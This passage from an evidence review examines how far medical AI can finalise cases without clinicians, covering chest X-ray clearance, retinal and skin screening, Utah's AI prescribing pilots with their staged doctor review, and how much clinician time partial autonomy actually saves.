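Finalising these X-rays would have saved about 400 readings for each significant miss. In the Spanish mammography trial, the software saved about 3,600 readings for each cancer it missed. In the earlier example, a missed breast cancer counted as much as 2,000 wasted readings. On that basis, finalising the chest X-rays is worthwhile only if the average significant miss does less than a fifth as much harm as a missed breast cancer. Missing a small collection of fluid that clears up by itself might do that little harm, but missing a lung tumour would not.

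The software recognised only 35% of the X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, and a stricter threshold would lower that share. Storey and colleagues suggest using the software to move apparently normal X-rays down the reporting queue.

### How often do serious misses occur?

Two other large studies graded the AI's misses. Sonam Vadera and colleagues compared ChestLink with reports on 82,761 British X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Vasilev's *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* describes how researchers in Moscow ran three AI products on 575,549 X-rays from preventive health checks. The table compares their results with those of the NHS and Danish studies. The rates in the last column are calculated from the published numbers.

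| Study | Share of X-rays cleared | Reference standard | Serious misses among cleared X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, red dot | 20% | One radiologist audited each cleared X-ray | None in 930 |
| Plesner and colleagues, ChestLink | 8.5% | Chest radiologists re-read every X-ray | 1 in 130 |
| Vadera and colleagues, ChestLink | About 12% | Original reports | 15, or about 1 in 670 |
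| Storey and colleagues, Annalise | 20% | Original reports, with expert review of disagreements | 31, or about 1 in 400 |
| Moscow study, three products | 54.8% | Radiologists' reports | 290, or about 1 in 1,090 |

The Danish rate comes from a single case of pneumonia, so it is weak evidence of how common such misses are. Differences between the other studies may also be due more to the patients and the definition of a serious miss than to the software.

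The share of X-rays that software can clear depends on the patients. In the nine-site study by Dyer and colleagues, red dot cleared about half of the X-rays from people aged 18 to 30, but only 3.4% from people in their seventies and 0.2% from people in their eighties. Across hospital sites, the share ranged from 3.5% to 30.6%. At visa centres in the United Arab Emirates, where about 1.5% of 1.3 million X-rays were abnormal, software cleared 71.5%. A hospital that treats mostly older people would gain much less from the same product than one that treats mostly younger people.

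Vasilev and colleagues conclude in their review that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Several of these researchers also ran the Moscow study, which their review rates as having a low risk of bias and uses as a benchmark.

The review's specificity figures are hard to believe. It gives the Moscow system a specificity of 100%, which would mean that none of the 260,058 X-rays left to radiologists was normal. It calculates a specificity of 98.3% for Dyer's 2021 study, which would mean that red dot cleared nearly every normal X-ray, but the nine-site study a year later found that it cleared about 40% of them. The review's pooled specificity of 94.8%, with a confidence interval from 53.0% to 99.7%, is therefore not a useful guide to how much work a hospital could save. The number of abnormalities missed among cleared X-rays doesn't depend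 on the specificity calculation.

### ChestLink in hospitals

ChestLink has a European certificate for autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays, and Nash and colleagues describe it as the first product to receive one. The Swedish company Sectra now owns it, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. Hospitals have been slower to let AI report X-rays without a radiologist.

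Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018. They first tried to generate complete reports automatically, but accounting for each patient's clinical situation proved too difficult, so they switched to separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones. According to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*, in tests on about 20,000 X-rays, ChestLink could report 15% to 20% as normal with a sensitivity of 99.9%. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't explain how the hospital established which X-rays were abnormal. Leiden has not moved to fully autonomous reporting, partly because the rules there still require a physician to validate the results.

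Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, is taking a similar route. According to Oxipit, ChestLink drafts reports for normal X-rays and radiologists review them, with autonomous use as a later goal. Neither hospital can yet provide outcomes for patients whose X-rays no radiologist read. Their radiologists can learn how often they disagree with ChestLink, although seeing its draft first could sway them towards agreeing with it.

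### Retinal images: a result for every readable picture

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a GP practice or diabetes clinic photograph both eyes. The software then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should return in a year. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the patient needs new ones or a specialist's examination.

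IDx-DR selects cases by image quality instead of confidence in the result. A patient just below the threshold for disease gets a final negative result, whereas ChestLink would leave a similarly borderline X-ray to a radiologist. IDx-DR can therefore give a result for nearly every patient, but it has no way to leave the patients it is most likely to get wrong to a clinician.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy from retinal images. The trial recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known history of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites, where existing staff took the images after four hours of training. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them (87.4%). It gave a correct negative result to 556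 of the other 621 (89.5%).

The researchers had recruited some participants because they were at higher risk. After adjusting for this, sensitivity was 87.2%, above the preset target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7%, above the preset target of 82.5%. The software produced a result for 96.1% of participants whose eyes experts could grade.

Still, 25 of the 581 negative results were wrong, or about 1 in 23. This is much higher than the rate of serious misses on chest X-rays. But more-than-mild retinopathy is often not yet a threat to sight, and patients who follow the advice are tested again a year later.

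The reference standard was stronger than in most of the chest X-ray studies because it used better information than the software received, rather than a second opinion on the same picture. Specialist photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the retina and scans of its layers, and an independent reading centre graded them.

The definition of disease can change an AI's measured sensitivity. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR in a diabetes care programme in the Dutch town of Hoorn and graded the same patients on two established scales. Its sensitivity was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other, which counted milder damage as disease.

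Autonomous AI can also test people whom no specialist would otherwise examine. ACCESS, an American randomised trial published by Wolf and colleagues in 2024, offered 164 young people with diabetes either an immediate test with the software or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred. A test with a sensitivity of 87% finds far more disease than a more accurate examination that most patients never have. However, the trial measured attendance, and was too small and short to show whether the testing saved anyone's sight.

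### Skin lesions: discharge without a dermatologist

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and suggests the most serious condition it might be. NHS services use it for patients whose GPs have referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. Each service decides whether a dermatologist checks the lesions that DERM classes as benign or the patient goes home on the software's result alone.

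*Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma*, by Phillips, Marsden and colleagues (2019), tested an early version of the software on photographs of 1,550 lesions from 514 patients at British hospitals. With the threshold low enough to catch every melanoma, the software correctly cleared 64.8% of the other lesions. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the results, so the study does not show that a service could expect to catch every melanoma among new patients.

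Skin studies have an unusual advantage because a laboratory can examine a removed lesion and settle whether it was cancer. But doctors don't remove lesions that look harmless. In the 2019 study, about two-thirds of the lesions had no biopsy, so the researchers had to rely on a clinician's judgement that they were benign. The same lack of biopsies affects discharged patients. If DERM and a dermatologist both consider a melanoma harmless, nobody will learn of the mistake until the patient returns, perhaps to a different hospital.

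In 2025, DERM received European certification for autonomous use as a Class III medical device, the highest risk class. The same year, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, completed an early assessment that allowed services to use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence. NICE thought DERM could roughly halve the number of urgent referrals dermatologists have to assess, compared with dermatologists reviewing photographs remotely. It also wanted more evidence on how well DERM works for people with black or brown skin.

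This recommendation is conditional. NICE uses this type of assessment for technologies that look promising but lack enough evidence for a full assessment. The missing evidence includes what happens to patients after discharge, which matters more here than another comparison with dermatologists' opinions.

### Prevalence, harm and a second chance

Negative predictive value varies with prevalence, so it cannot show which of these uses is safest. The risk to a patient also depends on how the missed disease progresses and whether anyone will look again.

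| Setting | How common is disease? | What can a miss lead to? | Is there a later check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | Under 1% have cancer | A later cancer diagnosis | The next screening round, two or three years later |
| NHS chest X-rays | Nearly half had a reported abnormality in the silent trial | Anything from no harm to a delayed lung cancer diagnosis | None scheduled, but a doctor is often still treating the symptoms |
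| Retinal images | About a quarter had more than mild retinopathy in the American trial | Usually slow damage to sight | Another test after a year |
| Urgent skin referrals | More common than in the general population, because a GP was already worried | A melanoma may spread | None scheduled; the patient must notice a change and return |

Of the three uses, retinal screening offers the best chance of catching disease that the AI missed, provided that patients attend their next test. The disease usually develops slowly, and the next test comes fairly soon. A missed melanoma may allow less time, and the patient has to seek any later check after being told that the lesion is harmless.

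The doctor who requested a chest X-ray can act as a check on the software. Nash and colleagues propose a workflow in which that doctor can ask a radiologist to read an X-ray the software has cleared. They note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. But some doctors will stop looking for cancer once they receive a normal report. In LungIMPACT, the English trial of AI prioritisation, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days for patients whose cancer both the software and the radiologist had missed, compared with 38 days when both had judged the X-ray abnormal, according to UCLH BRC. Smaller tumours and milder symptoms probably explain part of that gap, but a normal result may also have contributed.

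*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a faster safeguard at a clinic in Singapore. Doctors there can look at X-rays that the AI classifies as normal and treat the patient straight away, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. Patients get an early answer, and a missed tumour goes unreported for a day instead of months, but radiologists still read just as many X-rays.

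## Can AI finalise consultations and prescriptions?

Utah is running pilots that let AI renew some prescriptions and treat some cases of acne. Doctors approve every decision at first, then check only a sample if the software does well. It is harder here to identify the cases that need no clinician, because the software relies on a conversation as well as any photographs, and because it prescribes drugs.

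### What a conversation changes

A mammography program receives similar images of every woman, but a program that holds a consultation relies mainly on what the patient tells it, which depends on what it asks. Someone on a blood thinner might not think to mention a new painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding. If the program never asks, a doctor who reads the conversation afterwards may not realise that anything is missing.

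This also makes the software harder to test. Researchers can run a new program on 100,000 old mammograms whose outcomes they know. They can't rerun old consultations, because a new program would ask different questions and nobody knows how the patients would have answered. Developers have to test the program with written cases, actors or real patients under supervision.

A consultation also has no single score to calibrate, because it can lead to many diagnoses, each with several treatments. A mammography program estimates the probability of one disease, so a service can set a threshold for it. In a consultation, software could correctly assign a high probability to high blood pressure and still choose a drug that harms the patient's kidneys. Utah therefore relies mostly on fixed rules about which patients and drugs the AI may handle, much like the delegation criteria that Jia and colleagues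 propose.

When AI finalises a prescription, mistakes can also take effect sooner. A patient can take the first dose of a wrongly prescribed drug the same day, unless a pharmacist notices the problem. But passing the case to a doctor can also be risky, because a patient who waits weeks for an appointment may run out of a drug they need.

### Utah's two kinds of pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with other regulators to relax state rules while a company tests an AI product. According to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026), the office's October 2025 agreement with Doctronic led to the first American programme in which a chatbot could renew prescriptions without a doctor. The service opened in January 2026.

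Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs, for a more recent prescription. A chatbot then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software sends it to the pharmacy.

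Nolla Health announced the second kind of pilot on 5 October 2026. Its app diagnoses acne and starts treatment, which the company says no American state regulator other than Utah's has authorised AI to do. The patient fills in a questionnaire, scans their face from five angles and receives a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, as Leib (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*. The software scores the acne's severity and chooses from eight approved treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026).

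The table combines these accounts with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days | Assesses acne and issues a first prescription |
| Eligible cases | About 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions | Adults with mild-to-moderate acne |
| Exclusions | Controlled drugs, new drugs and changes of dose | Severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment, and all drugs taken by mouth |
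| When a doctor takes over | Conflicting information, a newer prescription with a different dose, a possible complication, or a request from the patient or pharmacist | Worsening acne, a mismatch in the patient's identity or record, any safety concern, or a request from the patient |
| First stage | A doctor approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, for the first 250 in each group of drugs | Two doctors independently approve each prescription, for the first 100 patients |
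| Second stage | A doctor reviews every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, for the next 400 patients |
| Third stage | Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Doctors review at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every escalation or side effect |

Nolla's pilot allows AI to prescribe without direct human oversight, as headlines described, but only from the second stage. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months from the day the product becomes available.

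Utah has also approved prescription renewal pilots by August AI and Legion Health, and a pilot by Expect Fitness that assesses patients and gives them physiotherapy exercises. Legion renews psychiatric drugs for stable patients and hands over anyone with signs of suicidality or mania.

### What has the renewal pilot shown?

Before the launch, Utah officials relied partly on a comparison in which Doctronic's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 cases, according to Medical Economics (2026). In Axios's *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a state spokesperson cited a similar figure as evidence about the AI's prescribing. But the cases were urgent-care consultations, in which patients arrive with a new problem, so they do not show whether the AI can tell when a long-term drug is no longer suitable. Doctronic's chief executive also co-wrote the study.

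Software can easily match doctors' decisions most of the time if most requests are straightforward. If doctors would refuse only 1 renewal in 100, software that approved everything would match their decisions 99% of the time. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report match rates for approvals and refusals separately, which would reveal this problem.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

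Doctors were still approving every renewal at that point, so the lack of serious incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The disagreements are more informative, but the update doesn't report how many there were or how many renewals there were in total. Doctors who see the AI's recommendation before making their own decision may also agree with it too readily.

The state later tightened the rule for relaxing review. Originally, Doctronic could leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, so many easy renewals of one type of drug could have helped a riskier type advance. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250. Even if 250 renewals contained no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 83, so the reviews in the second stage matter as well.

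### Doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

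The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that specialists had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. That answers the worry about immediate danger, but not the board's objection to what happens once those checks end.

The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, also warned of serious risks if AI prescribes without a doctor's input. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports concerns that AI might miss subtle signs or drug interactions, and that people with addictions might manipulate it. The ban on controlled drugs removes much of the second risk. But Doctronic's original list included a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence, which the state has since removed.

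Missing medical records may be a bigger problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but may not show blood tests, new diagnoses or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. It also acknowledges that the missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

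They nevertheless decided against requiring access to a full record. Doctors and pharmacists already renew some prescriptions without one, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Without an AI renewal, some of these people may go without their medication. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both.

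Part of the memorandum's reasoning is weak, namely that a full record would add only modest safety because the pilot already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memorandum itself names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests as relevant to statins, and Doctronic's list includes both kinds of drug. It also proposes requiring a recent blood test before patients continue chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list.

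The same document proposes stricter rules for the riskiest drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for example, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. Patients would also need a doctor's appointment after about 90 days. The state has removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

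### Why start with acne?

Nolla's pilot gives AI a larger clinical role but less opportunity to cause serious harm. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that side effects of the eight treatments are limited to local irritation or dryness. Under the earlier cost rule, a doctor's review is less worthwhile when errors do little harm, so a service can tolerate more mistakes.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events and at least 95% agreement with doctors, which allows up to 5 disagreements in the first 100 prescriptions. Legion needs agreement above 98% on its first 250 renewals, then above 99% on the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. This allows at most 4 disagreements in the first 250.

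Prescribing even a low-risk cream carries some risk, because a patient may not know or disclose that she is pregnant, and a rash that resembles acne may have another cause. If none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 33. Lowering that limit to about 1 in 170 would take 500 patients without serious harm.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported in October that some patients had begun receiving prescriptions. The pilot is too new to show whether their acne improves. If a severe adverse event occurs, Nolla must tell regulators within 24 hours and have doctors review every prescription again.

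### A doctor approves every consultation

Google's guardrailed AMIE interviews patients by text without a doctor taking part, and may not give them individual medical advice. It then drafts a summary, possible diagnoses and a treatment plan. In every case, a primary care doctor edits and approves these before the patient receives any advice.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google researchers tested this arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. They compared the AI with primary care doctors, and with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who all interviewed patients under the same restrictions as the AI. The AI gathered information better, proposed better diagnoses and plans, and led to better final decisions after a doctor's review. Reviewing the AI's work took doctors less time than full consultations had taken in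 earlier research.

The comparison probably underestimated the human clinicians, who do not normally have to withhold all advice while interviewing a patient. It also did not test what happens when nobody reviews the plan. A doctor who must approve the plan can stop a dangerous treatment before it reaches the patient, whereas the reviews in the second stage of Utah's pilots may come after the patient has started taking the drug. But a doctor who sees only the AI's interview may still miss something the AI never asked about.

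### AI physiotherapy in the NHS

Flok Health, a British company, offers appointments without a physiotherapist to NHS patients with back pain. The patient watches recorded clips of a physiotherapist and answers questions on screen, and the software uses the answers to choose the next clip and the exercises. This makes the conversation much less open-ended than one with a chatbot. Patients unsuitable for the service go to a human clinician.

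An NHS service in Cambridgeshire reported that its waiting list for back pain roughly halved in about three months in 2025, when it offered patients Flok's appointments. This suggests that AI can take on many patients, but a shorter list does not show that they recovered as well as they would have with a physiotherapist. Exercises are usually low-risk, and the greater danger is that the software misses the rare patient whose back pain comes from cancer, an infection or pressure on the spinal nerves.

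### What can simulated cases show?

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses language models to work through a case step by step, choosing questions and tests before making a diagnosis. In peer-reviewed results reported in October 2026, it diagnosed two sets of cases more accurately than generalist physicians, and its tests had a lower estimated cost. The research used simulations, not real consultations, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

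Microsoft first described the system in June 2025, using a simulation of this kind built from 304 difficult published cases. The AI or a doctor started with a short description of the case and had to ask for everything else, which another language model supplied. If the published case did not include a requested test result, that model invented a plausible one. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for 21 physicians, who could not look anything up.

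This is good evidence that AI can decide what to ask and which tests to order, which a study that supplies all the facts at once cannot show. The method also lets researchers give doctors and AI the same case, and test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk.

The published cases are much weaker evidence about safe autonomy. Every case had a diagnosis to find, and most were unusual. An ordinary clinic sees many people with minor problems, for whom the best decision may be to do nothing, and the published cases cannot show how often the AI would order unnecessary tests for these patients. Real patients also forget symptoms or describe them vaguely.

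Simulations could test whether an AI recognises when to hand over to a doctor, but only if researchers include cases that need a handover and score the AI's decision. A high average accuracy does not show which of the remaining errors a doctor would have caught. An AI that diagnoses a patient correctly may also still choose an unsafe treatment.

### Does treatment choice lag behind diagnosis?

In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), the physician Andrew Parsons argues that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. This is plausible because the best treatment depends on the patient's other illnesses and what the patient is willing to accept, and there may be no single right answer.

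Trials with GPT-4 support only a weaker version of this claim. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it. In the later trial of treatment decisions, GPT-4 alone did about as well as doctors who used it, so its lead over unaided doctors was smaller. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so even the smaller lead is uncertain.

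GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are much stronger, so these trials cannot show whether a gap remains in late 2026. The experiment by Lopez and colleagues included newer models, but it measured how easily a clinician's suggestions could mislead the models, not whether the models chose worse treatments than doctors did.

In Doctronic's urgent-care study, the AI matched doctors more often on treatment (99.2%) than on diagnosis (81%), probably because different minor illnesses often need the same treatment. A mistake in choosing among eight acne creams may also do little harm, but a mistake in renewing a heart drug for someone with several illnesses could be serious, even though the AI only has to decide whether the prescription should continue.

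## How much work does partial autonomy remove, and what does it leave?

AI that finalises 60% of cases saves less than 60% of clinicians' time, because the cases it finalises are the ones they would have dealt with fastest. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 mammograms in an hour. The 60 most clearly normal ones take 20 seconds each, or 20 minutes in total, and the other 40 take a minute each. If software finalises the 60, the radiologist still has 40 minutes of reading to do, so reading time falls by only a third.

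### How quick are the normal cases?

The times in that example are assumptions, and the real difference may be smaller. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on exams the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The tagged exams made up 59.4% of the AI group, so at those speeds they took about 46% of the reading time.

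PRAIM's radiologists could see the tag and could open a list of only the exams tagged normal, to read one after another. They probably read these exams faster than they would have without AI, but the researchers could not time readings in the control group. A service without AI might therefore save more than 46% of its reading time by letting software finalise these exams, while one that already shows radiologists the tag has had part of that benefit.

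AI support tends to save the most time on the same easy cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, it saved an average of 18 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11 seconds on those with cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the reading time for normal X-rays from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds but saved no time on X-rays with findings.

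Software can save much more time when it also drafts the report. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays unaided, then again at least four weeks later with AI drafts. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for normal X-rays, and from 3 minutes to just under 2 minutes for the most urgent ones.

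Normal X-rays made up 39% of the total in that study but, based on median times, took only about 13% of the reporting time once radiologists had the drafts. A hospital that already used such drafts would therefore save little more time by letting AI finalise the normal X-rays. However, the measured savings may be too high, because the radiologists had seen every X-ray before and a different computer system recorded the times in each session. The study also did not measure accuracy, and 12 seconds leaves little time for an independent check.

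### What have studies of working hospitals found?

*Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in routine clinical work. Of the 33 that measured time, 22 reported a saving, but it was statistically significant in only 13. The researchers then pooled 12 comparable studies in three groups and found no significant effect on the time taken to read CT scans, the length of a colonoscopy, or the time until radiologists reported a suspected brain haemorrhage.

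The studies disagreed so much that the pooled results rule out neither a useful time saving nor a loss. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest. Only two used AI as a gatekeeper that excluded some cases from clinicians' review, and neither measured clinicians' time. The review therefore offers no direct evidence on how many hours partial autonomy saves.

Results in newer reviews are also mixed. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (2025) found efficiency gains in 22 of 31 studies, no change in seven and losses in two. In one study covered by *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reporting time fell from 170 to 66 seconds; it hardly changed in another and rose from about 4.0 to 4.7 minutes in a third.

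### Work that AI adds

Detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its marks are false, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). In the Singapore study by Sridharan and colleagues, radiologists removed at least one of the software's suggested findings from 47% of the X-rays.

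In GEMINI, the Aberdeen evaluation, the 1,345 additional checks led to 11 cancers being found, or about one for every 122 checks, though about 90% of the checks took no longer than an ordinary reading. de Vries and colleagues calculate that a stricter threshold would have required 896 checks and found 10 of those cancers, so the other 449 checks led to only one more.

AI can also create work for other departments. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026), AI support lengthens the inspection part of a colonoscopy by only 9 seconds, but doctors using it remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps. These growths are usually harmless, and examining them adds to pathology costs.

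In breast screening, a recall takes more of a radiologist's time than any other added step. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, allow one minute of a radiologist's time for each screening reading in Norway and one hour for each recalled woman, so an additional recall takes as much time as 60 readings.

AITIC, the Spanish trial of partial autonomy, measured readings rather than hours. Its AI strategy needed 39,834 fewer readings than standard double reading but led to about 222 more recalls. At an hour each, those recalls would take about 222 hours. The table shows how much time would be left under different assumptions about the exams the software cleared.

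| Assumed time per reading of a cleared exam | Reading time saved | Time saved after the additional recalls |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, as in the Norwegian estimate | 664 hours | 442 hours |
| 39 seconds, the mean for tagged exams in PRAIM | 432 hours | 210 hours |
| 20 seconds, as in the opening example | 221 hours | None |

This calculation assumes that radiologists spent the same time on the remaining exams under both strategies. The additional recalls led to 30 more cancer diagnoses. These recalls came from exams that radiologists still read, so a service that kept the number of recalls unchanged would still save the full amount of reading time.

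Partial autonomy could reduce later work. When the PRAIM researchers recalculated their results as if nobody had read the tagged exams, the rate of consensus conferences was 19.4% lower than in the control group. Each conference involves several radiologists, so this could save substantial time if radiologists read the remaining exams as before.

Even a large cut in screening readings may free little of a radiologist's working week. Hovda and colleagues found that these readings took only 9% of Norwegian breast radiologists' time in 2024, or 6.5 of 70.7 full-time equivalent posts. The rest of their work included assessing recalled women and seeing patients with symptoms. Halving the readings would save 4.5% of their time, and an increase in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% of women would more than cancel that saving. Readings took from about 5% to 21% of radiologists' time depending on the centre,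 so some centres would benefit much more than others.

The same limit applies in pathology. Jia and colleagues note that large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of laboratories' tissue samples. In the earlier example, software finalised 193 of every 1,000 such biopsies, which would be about 2% of all a laboratory's samples. The saving in pathologists' time would probably be smaller, because these would be the most clearly normal biopsies.

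### More cancer among the remaining exams

Disease is more common in the exams left to clinicians than in the full set. In AITIC, the two strategies together found 252 cancers in 31,301 exams, or 0.8%. The software cleared 19,917 exams, including 11 with cancer. That left 241 cancers in the 11,384 exams radiologists would read, or 2.1%.

A radiologist who used to read 5,000 exams a year, including about 40 with cancer, would now read about 1,800, including 38 or 39 with cancer. Nearly all of the roughly 3,200 exams removed would be normal.

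This can change how suspicious an image must look before a radiologist acts on it. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested this with 758 old Swedish mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the double-reading, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with AI support. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the set. The table compares their results with the original decisions in routine screening, counting an exam as flagged if either reader selected it.

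| Readers | Exams flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 34% | 64% | 96% | 80% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 59% | 84% | 67% | 75% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 46% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| AI alone | 36% | 69% | 96% | 82% |

The study radiologists found many more of the cancers than the original readers, but they also flagged about a third of the healthy women. They were no better overall at telling the two groups apart. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and, without realising it, became more willing to flag an exam.

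AI support partly reversed this. The researchers used a software threshold that matched the specificity of an average radiologist in routine screening, and the software's advice moved the study radiologists back towards that level. When these radiologists changed an assessment after seeing the AI output, they withdrew a flag in 168 of 174 cases. In 57 of those 168 cases, the woman had cancer. They seldom withdrew flags they had been fairly sure of.

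Prevalence may not explain all of the difference from routine screening. The original readers were different people, and they had earlier mammograms and information about symptoms, which the study radiologists lacked. False alarms in the study also had no consequences for patients. Half the women in the study set had cancer, far more than the 2.1% in AITIC, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

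Radiologists are partly right to recall women more readily when the software has not cleared their images. On AITIC's figures, if a radiologist would normally give an image a 1% chance of showing cancer, knowing that the software had not cleared it could raise that chance to as much as 2.6%. The true increase would usually be smaller because the radiologist and the software judge the same image, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, and so rely on some of the same evidence.

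Services would also need new benchmarks for their radiologists. Under AITIC's AI strategy, the recall rate was 5.5% of all women screened, but about 15% of those whose exams radiologists read. A radiologist's recall rate could therefore triple mostly because normal exams had been removed from the count.

An hour of reading under partial autonomy may also be more tiring than an hour of ordinary screening, because a list with few easy cases gives a radiologist less relief between difficult ones. However, Wenderott and colleagues found no study that measured mental workload separately.

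### Could clinicians lose skills?

Trainees learn to recognise disease partly by seeing how much healthy people vary. Under partial autonomy, they would see few of the most clearly normal cases, though they would still see many healthy people. In AITIC, radiologists were left with about 46 exams without a known cancer for each one with cancer. But the software had rated these exams more suspicious than the rest, so a trainee who saw no others might get a distorted idea of what is normal.

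The available evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen and a doctor decides what to remove. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced this software. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

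*Augmentation or erosion?* treats this fall as an early signal, because the study compared two three-month periods and did not assign patients at random. Differences between the two groups of patients, or changes over time, could explain some of it.

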